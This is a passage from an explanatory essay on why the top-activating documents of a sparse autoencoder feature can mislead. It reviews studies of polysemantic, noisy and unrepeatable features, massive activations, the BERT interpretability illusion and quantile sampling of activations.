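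To look for hedging in real language models, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 new features to each, and continued training. They trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old features had been pure, the newcomers should not have changed them. In fact, the old features' directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance would predict. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. (Feature absorption, a related fault in which a narrow feature keeps a broader one from firing, gets worse as SAEs grow.)

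However, hedging does not explain the researcher's list very well, because it mixes concepts that tend to occur together. In one case study, the team added a single feature, which fired on web-page code for loading style sheets. The old feature that changed most fired on "rel", an attribute used in the same code. When two concepts in the toy model tended not to occur together, the feature absorbed a negative amount of the second concept, which would then lower the feature's activation.

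A short calculation supports this. Suppose two equally common concepts never occur together and the SAE has one feature for both. The average squared error is the same whether the feature points along one concept or halfway between them, because it captures either all of one or half of each. The sparsity penalty, however, is lower for a feature that points along one concept. That feature fires at 1 on one kind of text only, while a halfway feature fires at 0.71 on both kinds, for a total of 1.41. Hedging could plausibly combine drug doses with vitamins, which often appear in the same papers, but there is less reason to expect it to add water pipes.

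Superposition could still make the feature activate on unrelated concepts. If two concepts have overlapping directions in the language model, a strong example of one will partly match a feature for the other. The SAE's thresholds should remove most of these partial matches, so I expect the remaining ones to show up mainly as weak activations.

Training does not measure meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that, as a result, the SAEs that best balance sparsity and reconstruction are routinely polysemantic.

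### SAEs trained only on medicine

If the SAE has too few features, one remedy is to give it fewer concepts to cover. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby argue that an SAE trained on broad text uses its features for common, generic patterns and has few left for specialised ones. They trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on broad text.

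On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variation in the activation vectors than Gemma Scope SAEs. They also damaged the model's predictions less when their reconstructions replaced the original vectors. The specialised SAEs' features had labels such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations". The Gemma Scope features listed for comparison include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

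This is good evidence that broad SAEs miss specialised concepts, but not that they combine several of them in one feature. A feature for "often" is dull but has one meaning, and in the team's tests a language model could use its label to predict where it fired with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines precision, the share of predicted firings that are real, with recall, the share of real firings that are predicted. A perfect score is 1.) A simple linear formula could also partly predict the Gemma Scope SAEs' errors, which suggests that these SAEs had omitted some directions altogether. The team did not measure how many features in either kind of SAE had several meanings.

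Features may not follow medical subjects even when the SAE is trained on a narrow corpus. One of the specialised SAE's features fires on "lapse" in descriptions of both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. Someone sorting its top documents by organ would see two meanings, although the feature fires on the same string of letters in both cases.

### What two meanings do to the ranking

An invented example shows what a mixed feature would look like to someone reading its top documents. Let the feature point along (u₁ + u₂)/√2, halfway between two perpendicular concepts, and let its threshold be 2. Concept 1 is drug doses and concept 2 is the flow of water through pipes. The activation is

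ReLU((u₁ + u₂)/√2 · x − 2)

For a document that contains only concept 1, at strength 10, the match is 10/√2 = 7.07, and subtracting the threshold leaves 5.07. The table gives other cases.

| Document | Match with the feature | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses at strength 10 | 7.07 | 5.07 |
| Water in pipes at strength 10 | 7.07 | 5.07 |
| Water in pipes at strength 5 | 3.54 | 1.54 |
| Water in pipes at strength 2.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
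| Both at strength 10 | 14.14 | 12.14 |

A consistent list of top-activating documents does not rule out a second meaning. If drug doses and water in pipes both activate the feature at strength 10 somewhere in the corpus, the top of the ranking will mix medicine with engineering, and the reader will know that something needs explaining. But if water in pipes never exceeds strength 5, every document where drug doses activate the feature above 5 will outrank every document about pipes. Suppose there are 200 such drug documents and 300 pipe documents at strength 5, and the feature fires on no others. The first 200 places will all go to medicine, and the label will be "drug doses", although most of the documents that activate the feature are about pipes.

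The last row shows that a document with both concepts would score far higher than a document with either alone. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network has room for only one of two concepts that always occur together, it uses this halfway direction for the pair. If the feature arose in that way, and the corpus resembles the training data, the top documents should each combine the two subjects, instead of some covering one and some the other.

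### Giving one feature several labels

Most explainers return one label per feature, which hides a second meaning even when the examples contain it. Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, designed a method that always returns five:

1. Cut a web corpus into excerpts of 512 tokens, average the feature's activation over each excerpt, and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%.
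2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with an embedding model, and use k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask it for a description.
4. Measure how similar the five descriptions are to one another. Low similarity suggests that the feature is polysemantic.

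In GPT-2 XL, one neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for the articles "a" and "an". Another neuron received some version of the label "units of time" for nearly every cluster.

To test a label, the team had Gemini write ten texts that fitted it, then compared the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 unrelated ones. If each fitting text is paired with each unrelated text, the score, AUC, is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation, so guessing would give about 0.5. The team tested about 60 neurons or features from each model.

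| What the team labelled | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Earlier method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 is the score of the best of PRISM's five labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.64 that the earlier method got from a single label. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.85 against 0.65, which is still a substantial gain, though PRISM's average label does no better than the earlier method's only label.

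PRISM's five labels brought no gain for SAE features. The test may be part of the reason. An SAE feature might fire on only two or three tokens in a text of several hundred, so averaging dilutes its activation. The formula also counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that stays at zero on both texts produces a tie. This could explain why the average for Gemma Scope fell below 0.5. The five labels for Gemma Scope features were also the most similar to one another, which the team takes as a sign that these features are the most monosemantic. Five labels can be alike and all wrong, so I think this is weak evidence while the labels predict so little.

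PRISM can also count one meaning as several when the first reading is correct. Embedding models tend to group texts by subject, so a feature for mistakes in code might have one cluster for Python, one for C and one for Scheme. The highlighted tokens could lead Gemini to describe all three clusters the same way, but if it described the programming languages instead, PRISM would count three meanings.

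The clusters are not always coherent. One cluster from a GPT-2 Small SAE feature received a label that combined International Business Machines with cystic fibrosis. Another cluster's label combined a vaccine, investor-owned utilities and couples counselling. Sorting the excerpts into five groups did not solve the researcher's problem in these cases. There may be more than five meanings, or the excerpts may have nothing in common.

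The method is also slow. At the team's rate of nine minutes per feature, labelling all 24,576 features in the SAE that contains feature 5549 would take one graphics processor about five months.

### Several meanings, or one that nobody has named?

Someone who had never heard of mammals might conclude that a feature firing on whales, bats and hedgehogs has three meanings. Any claim that a feature is polysemantic could be wrong in the same way, because the documents may share a property that the labeller didn't notice.

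The missing description may also be hard to put into words. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes curved structures in a language model's activations, each of which an SAE covers with many features. In one that represents temperature, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a feature labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the features belong to a larger structure. If a feature covered an odd-shaped part of a structure that nobody had mapped, its documents could look unrelated because what they share is hard to describe.

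The mathematics allows both descriptions. In the invented example, call the feature's direction d, and let e be the perpendicular direction (u₁ − u₂)/√2. Then

10u₁ = 7.07d + 7.07e

10u₂ = 7.07d − 7.07e

We can describe the documents as containing two separate concepts, u₁ and u₂, or as sharing one property, d, which comes with a positive amount of e in medicine and a negative amount in engineering. Both descriptions give the same vectors, so we cannot choose between them by studying the same documents for longer.

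The two descriptions lead to different predictions about new documents. If d is a real property, some texts outside both fields should have it, and the feature should fire on them. If there are only two concepts, a text from a third field should activate the feature only if it also contains drug doses or water in pipes. The crop paper was a useful test for this reason. A single failure counts only against the property being tested, so the case for separate meanings gets stronger as more proposed properties fail on texts that weren't used to come up with them.

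If the feature has separate meanings, the clusters should also behave differently. A researcher could test this by writing new drug texts and new pipe texts and changing one detail at a time. If the feature stops firing on the drug texts when the dose is removed, but its firing on the pipe texts depends on flow rate and not on any detail that corresponds to the dose, the feature has two conditions for firing. Steering can add evidence, but it is harder to interpret, because a single property such as "increases with" could help a model predict "milligrams" in one text and "pressure" in another.

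Retraining with a larger SAE doesn't settle whether the feature has several meanings. A split into one feature for drugs and one for pipes would fit this reading, but a coherent feature for animals might also split into one for dogs and one for cats. *A Geometric View* describes how broad features in small SAEs often divide into narrower ones that rarely fire together.

The researcher can compare the labels by predicting the feature's activations on new texts, once from her best single description and once from the pair "drug doses" and "water in pipes". If the single description predicts equally well, she doesn't need two meanings. If the pair does clearly better, she should use the pair, even though someone may later find a description that covers both.

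## Third reading: the feature has no coherent meaning

Suppose neither the researcher's best single description nor the pair "drug doses" and "water in pipes" predicts the feature's activations well. She could keep looking for a better description, or she could conclude that there isn't one because the feature is a by-product of training the SAE, and leave it unlabelled.

A feature has no coherent meaning if nobody could describe when it fires without more or less listing the texts that activate it. Such a feature still has an exact condition for firing, because its activation is a fixed function of the model's activation vector. Nothing in SAE training prevents such features, since the loss doesn't measure meaning.

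### How many features look meaningless to experts

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps people decide whether a feature's labels fit and, if not, what went wrong. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE that decomposes the layer 31 activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they ranked the activating texts by activation strength and took five from each quarter of the ranking, so the 20 examples included weaker activations as well as the strongest.

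Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each generated a label, and each label received three scores. For the detection score, a scorer reads the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, it predicts whether the feature activates on the marked tokens in a text. The embedding score uses no scorer and measures whether the label's embedding is closer to those of activating texts than to those of other texts. Chance performance is 0.5 on all three scores.

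The experts then had to put each feature into one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels describe what the activating examples share | None |
| Missed Syntax | The examples share a surface pattern, such as a prefix, that the labels leave out | Explainer |
| Missed Context | The examples share a topic, field or tone that the labels leave out | Explainer |
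| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Noisy Activation | The examples are varied and share no coherent pattern | SAE |

Incoherent Splitting is hard to spot from one feature's examples. For example, feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. A label for either feature would look fine to someone who hadn't compared the two.

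Three researchers with between one and three years' experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the task. They could not read examples for all 16,384 features, so DECODE selected features for them to inspect and trained a classifier on their decisions to sort the rest. To separate noisy features from badly explained ones, the classifier used 11 numbers per feature and not the texts themselves. These numbers summarised the scores, the activations and the agreement between explainers.

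| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features put in a final category by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Noisy Activation, among these | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Well-Explained, among all 16,384 | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy Activation, among all 16,384 | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed Syntax, among all 16,384 | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Missed Context, among all 16,384 | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent Splitting, among all 16,384 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

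If the totals are right, nearly half of this SAE's features have no coherent meaning to label, and better explainers would not change that. Kim and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend retraining the SAE rather than rewriting the explainers' prompts. All three experts, working separately, found far more noisy features than features whose pattern the explainers had missed.

### Why the totals are uncertain

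The experts judged at most 106 features each by hand, so the classifier supplied over 99% of each column's totals. To check the classifier, the team built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors labelled these features separately, and the author then chose each final category after reading the model's reasons. The team measured agreement with the reference set using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the labels the classifier propagated from them scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

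The classifier's scores understate how well it works for this purpose. Its failures on Missed Syntax and Missed Context lower the average, but those categories made up only 27 of the 233 features, so the failures have little effect on the number of noisy features. The reference set also contains many borderline cases, because DECODE deliberately sends those to the experts. But the reference labels were one author's judgment, made with help from a model, so even a perfect score would only mean agreement with that author.

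A more useful question is how often the process confuses noisy features with well-explained ones. Combining manual and propagated labels, each expert's session recovered between 67% and 87% of the noisy features in the reference set, and between 55% and 75% of the well-explained ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that all features belong to one of these two categories and that a session recovers 77% of the noisy ones and 65% of the well-explained ones, the middle of each range. If the true share of noisy features is n, the session will report a share of

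0.77n + 0.35(1 − n)

With these error rates, a reported share of 45% implies a true share, n, of about 24%. The error rates come from unusually difficult features, so this isn't a serious estimate of the true share, but it shows that errors of this size could make the reported share nearly twice the true one.

The system's design may also have influenced the result. Features whose average score falls below a cut-off go straight to the group that needs revision, and the team chose a default cut-off that splits the features roughly evenly. The hand-judged figures of 18% to 24% cannot replace that result, because DECODE did not choose those features at random. An expert who read 100 randomly chosen features would get an estimate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, plus any errors of judgment. One of the three experts similarly suggested that the system show a random sample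 of the classifier's confident decisions for checking.

Automatic scores are also a poor substitute for the experts. Kim and colleagues also sorted the features without human judgment, using fixed rules based on scores and the similarity between features. Of the noisy features in the reference set, these rules identified only 10% as noisy and classified 58% as well explained. A researcher who kept every feature with a good score would keep many features in which a careful reader finds no pattern.

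### Features that appear in only one training run

Some evidence for by-products doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the examples. Training an SAE starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If features are real parts of the language model, retraining with a different seed should find them again.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and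 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 is an angle of about 46°.)

Paulo and Belrose found that two training runs shared only 42% of their features, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that its features are not a complete or universal list of what the model uses.

One might reply that the model has more concepts than an SAE has room for, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. In its simplest form, this doesn't fit the data. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, the share missing from all eight other runs would be

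0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013, or about 1%

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some features must therefore be far more likely to recur than others. The reply could still hold if the model has very many rare concepts, each with a small chance of getting a feature. The features that fired least often did tend to have no counterpart in the other SAEs, but accidental directions might also fire rarely and have no counterpart.

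Many of the unmatched features were also easy to label. One, labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A feature without a counterpart can therefore still be meaningful, but features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average.

### One dominant direction, many ways to build it

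Massive activations are one well-understood cause of unrepeatable features. They are a few enormous numbers in a language model's activation vector that appear on a few tokens, often the first in a text. The model uses them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of its attention regardless of their meaning. Because these vectors are so long and point in much the same direction, that direction can account for most of the variation in a layer's activations.

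Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on SAEs in ten models. At the middle layers, the dominant direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. For each model they trained SAEs from several seeds, keeping the 64 largest activations per token. They then ranked the features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random, although one would expect the most important features to be the most repeatable.

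A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and suppose that a token's vector is 100v. An SAE could rebuild it with one feature that points along v. It could also use two features with the directions

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

If both features fire at 100, the u parts cancel and the sum is 100v, so the reconstruction is perfect. Another run could do the same with a different perpendicular direction, w. If w is also perpendicular to u, the similarity between its features and the first run's is only 0.25, so none match. The features look important because setting d₁ to zero leaves 50v − 87u, which gives the model a large amount of u that wasn't in the original vector.

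Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the features that fired. The choice of u and the division of work among the tiles are both arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to look for a concept behind each tile. Their top documents could come from any field. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the tiles fire almost exclusively on the special token at the start of every text. The token with the highest activation would therefore be a much better clue to a tile than the subjects of its top documents.

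Two experiments support this explanation. A penalty on activation size should discourage tiles, because d₁ and d₂ need a total activation of 200, while a single feature along v needs 100. When the team added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. In the second experiment, they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. This raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

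Labels also improved in some models. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, a scorer using the labels separated activating from non-activating texts with an average AUC of 0.551 before the repair, barely above chance, and 0.732 after it. When the explainer and scorer swapped roles, the AUC rose less, from 0.669 to 0.743. But scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Massive activations also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but the dominant direction, which is easy to reconstruct, accounted for about 99.89%. The SAEs missed a third of the remaining 0.11%, which includes nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another. That third is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so missing it barely lowers the overall figure.

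However, tiles can't account for DECODE's noisy features. There are too few tiles, and Gemma-2-9B was the least affected of the ten models, with 92% of its top 50 features recurring even without the repair. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs at layer 21 of that model, so layer 31 could differ. Even after the repair, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred, so most unrepeatable features must have another cause.

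### Do unrepeatable features mean anything?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to recur in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, and counted how many other runs contained a match for each feature. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

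Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. A researcher with limited time could therefore reasonably ignore them.

But many unstable features had clear labels. Typical ones were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "first names, especially when preceded by a description or title". Among features whose labels scored above 0.7 for detection, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. Most of the unstable features with good labels seem to respond to spelling, so their top documents would often come from unrelated fields. For example, a feature for words beginning with "Tor" could fire on torque, torsion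 and Toronto.

One of the stable features has a label that closely resembles the researcher's first guess. The label describes phrases about change with quantity or degree, especially "the ... the ..." and "increases/decreases with". SAEs can therefore repeatedly find the property she suspected in her three documents, at least in GPT-2, but this doesn't show that her own feature responds to it.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are not just noise. Together, their directions occupy fewer dimensions than the stable features' directions do, and they occupy much the same region from run to run. This could be because different pairs of directions can describe the same vectors, as in the example of drug doses and water pipes. Two SAEs could therefore cover the same region of activation space with features that don't match.

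The team tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, though, as the team acknowledges, some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

Too little training is another cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, but 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long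 before its individual features become stable. This matters for Delisle and Tan's study of massive activations, which also used only 5 million tokens, though a shortage of data wouldn't explain why the most important features were the least repeatable. More training doesn't solve the problem entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

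Recurrence separates trained models from untrained ones. When the team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still received labels with high detection scores. Recurrence is therefore good evidence that a feature reflects something the language model learned, whereas a plausible label is not. But a recurring feature doesn't necessarily represent a concept that a person would recognise. In five of Delisle and Tan's ten models, one or two features lay almost exactly along the dominant direction. These features recurred in every run, but they mainly track the model's massive activations.

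### When the reader misses the pattern

A feature that looks like noise may have a pattern that the reader missed. Failing to find a pattern in 20 examples is evidence that there isn't one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the reader looked. In the final stage, DECODE's experts had to choose between noise and a missed pattern, and they spent about a minute on each feature. One of them remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

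The second expert initially misjudged the labels for feature 10361. The explainers had agreed on the idea "missing", and the expert read that word before looking at the examples. The expert then searched the examples for the word, found few matches, and marked the labels as needing revision. In the next stage, the expert looked again, found that the examples did refer to missing things but in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to Well-Explained.

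The same expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. The other two experts looked at the examples first and made no such reversals, so Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to the order of reading and recommend that everyone start with the examples. Reading a suggested label first can narrow the search to one word, as it did here, but it can also make a bad label look right. For feature 582, the first expert saw no concept in the examples and adopted the explainers' phrase "careful examination of records". The expert noticed that several examples didn't fit only after rereading them.

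Accepting paraphrases also makes it easier for a label to fit by chance. If "citation omitted" counts as missing, then "no longer available", "unpaid" and "bald" might count too. The remedy, as before, is to test the label on new sentences, which the third expert asked to do but DECODE didn't allow.

The Noisy Activation category may also include features that belong to the second reading. Someone looking for one pattern in 20 examples could easily call a feature with three separate meanings noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need their own category, as may features that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. The noisy total therefore counts features for which the experts, or a classifier imitating them, found no single pattern in the input, and some could still have a meaning.

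A researcher's failure to find a description is weaker evidence that a feature is a by-product than a measurement that doesn't depend on who reads the texts. She has good reason to leave the feature unlabelled if it always peaks on the first token, points partly along the layer's dominant direction and disappears when she retrains the SAE. But if it reappears with every training seed and removing it makes the model's predictions worse, she should suspect that she has missed its meaning.

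## Fourth reading: the top documents are too skewed a sample to tell

The researcher's list may be too skewed a sample to show whether the feature tracks one shared property, has several meanings or has none. Her documents all come from one corpus and from the very top of the activation range. Such a sample can make a feature with several meanings look consistent, or a feature with one meaning look random.

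### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The best-known warning about such lists comes from a study of neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the model and took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from its final layer. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and ranked the sentences by each neuron's value.

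The sentences came from four datasets, and the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were different in each. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. The fourth dataset was a random sample of Wikipedia. Anyone who had only the Quora list would probably have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs", and nothing in the list would have suggested a problem.

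To see how common this was, the team showed annotators lists of ten sentences from a single dataset. Each list contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the vector space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset they were reading but not whether the sentences were random. Two annotators judged each list and noted any property the sentences shared.

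| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

For each neuron, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The sample was small, but the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there was no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent anything.

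### Why the lists looked meaningful

Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space of vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another. Similarly, northern Chile is desert and northern Norway is in the Arctic, so someone who had seen only Chile might think "north" means dry, and someone who had seen only Norway might think it means cold.

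Sentences with nearby vectors also tend to be alike, so ten sentences from a small part of a region will often share something even if the direction used to find them has no meaning. The team tested this by comparing how close the top sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so closeness may not be the whole explanation. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one found 1.6 patterns per list and another found 0.56.

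The team still found evidence that BERT's directions have some meaning. They divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's value and checked which words became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within one dataset, this happened for 23–30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. A neuron can therefore have some meaning that holds across datasets while its top sentences show something else.

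The same reasoning can explain a list that seems to have no pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten concepts, in a dataset where each sentence expresses only one concept. Its top ten sentences might each express a different concept, so they would look unrelated to a reader. The researcher has only three documents, which could easily look unrelated for the same reason.

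### Whether a more varied corpus helps

The obvious remedy is to rank documents from one large, mixed corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that this may have protected their study of neurons that help to predict one particular word. They took their prompts from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. For each of 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens), the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's datasets, and usually from three to five. A pattern that holds across such different sources is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Neo and colleagues also expected neurons tied to one word to behave more consistently than the neurons in the BERT study.

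But even when datasets are mixed, the top documents can still all come from one of them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one dataset. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

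SAE features have an advantage over BERT neurons here because they are zero on most texts. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every dataset has a plausible-looking top ten. A dataset that lacks an SAE feature's concept should produce few activations or only weak ones, which a reader can notice by checking the activation values. Bricken and colleagues set a stricter standard than a plausible-looking top ten. They wanted a description of when a feature fires to make sense on varied data, including artificial examples written to test it.

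### Further down the ranking

Even in an ideal corpus, the top documents show only the strongest activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, defines a feature's specificity as the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires. Specificity can change with activation strength, so a researcher's estimate depends on which documents they read.

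Suppose that a feature fires on 10,000 documents and that its label is "drug doses". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Activation | Documents | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 80 | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 80% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 0 to 2 | 8,000 | 20% |

The label fits 28% of the documents on which the feature fires. Someone who reads only the 20 strongest documents will conclude that it always fits, and someone who reads the same number from each of the five rows will put the figure at 69%.

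Reading the same number of documents from each row is sampling by equal intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did with 11 intervals. Sampling by quantiles instead means sorting the documents by activation, cutting the list into equal groups, and reading some from each. With five groups of 2,000, this gives the correct figure of 28% on average. But the strongest group contains everything above 2, and four random documents from it would include at least one above 6 only about 19% of the time. Quantiles are therefore better for seeing what a feature usually fires on, and equal intervals for seeing how its meaning changes with activation strength.

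Real features also tend to fit their labels less well at low activations, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. This could mean that weak activations are partly noise, or that the feature has a second meaning that the top documents don't show, as in the earlier example of drug doses and water pipes.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used quantile sampling in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted their detector to give understandable reasons for its decisions, so they needed reliable labels for its features. For each feature, they sorted the documents into quantiles by maximum activation and put the inactive documents in a separate group. An explainer read ten documents from across the groups, each cut to a short snippet around its strongest token, and wrote a label of at most 20 words. A scorer then read 50 documents and used the label to predict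 which group each came from. The label's score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true groups, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and about 0 when the scorer is guessing.

This is harder than predicting whether a feature fires, because the scorer must also predict how strongly. However, a scorer can do fairly well without getting the strength right. Suppose that the test includes equal numbers of inactive documents and documents from each of k active groups. A scorer that recognises every inactive document but puts all the others in a single group will get a correlation of

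√(3 / (k + 2))

This is 0.71 with four active groups and 0.50 with ten. For their main comparison, Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7. That cut-off is easier to pass with fewer groups, and with four or fewer a label could pass without predicting anything about strength.

The features above the cut-off carried much of the information the detector needed. With SAEs that had received extra training on texts from the detection task, the detector had an F1 score of 0.922 on one test set of unfamiliar texts, whether it used every feature or only those above the cut-off. With the original SAEs, applying the cut-off lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.809.

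### Texts that fit the label but leave the feature silent

Reading further down the ranking still misses some errors, because every document in it activates the feature to some degree. A feature labelled "drug doses" might fire only on texts about drug doses, yet fail to fire on half of them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts matching its label that activate it.

Anthropic tried to measure sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a feature's concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, so that researchers could check whether the feature fired on the relevant ones. The method found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to be useful, but it worked for three other features. The team concluded that their labels did not describe the features perfectly, and found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic. If so, each feature would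 miss part of the topic its label names.

A method like this can't easily distinguish a poor feature from a poor label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the problem by leaving out the label:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them from the top of the ranking.
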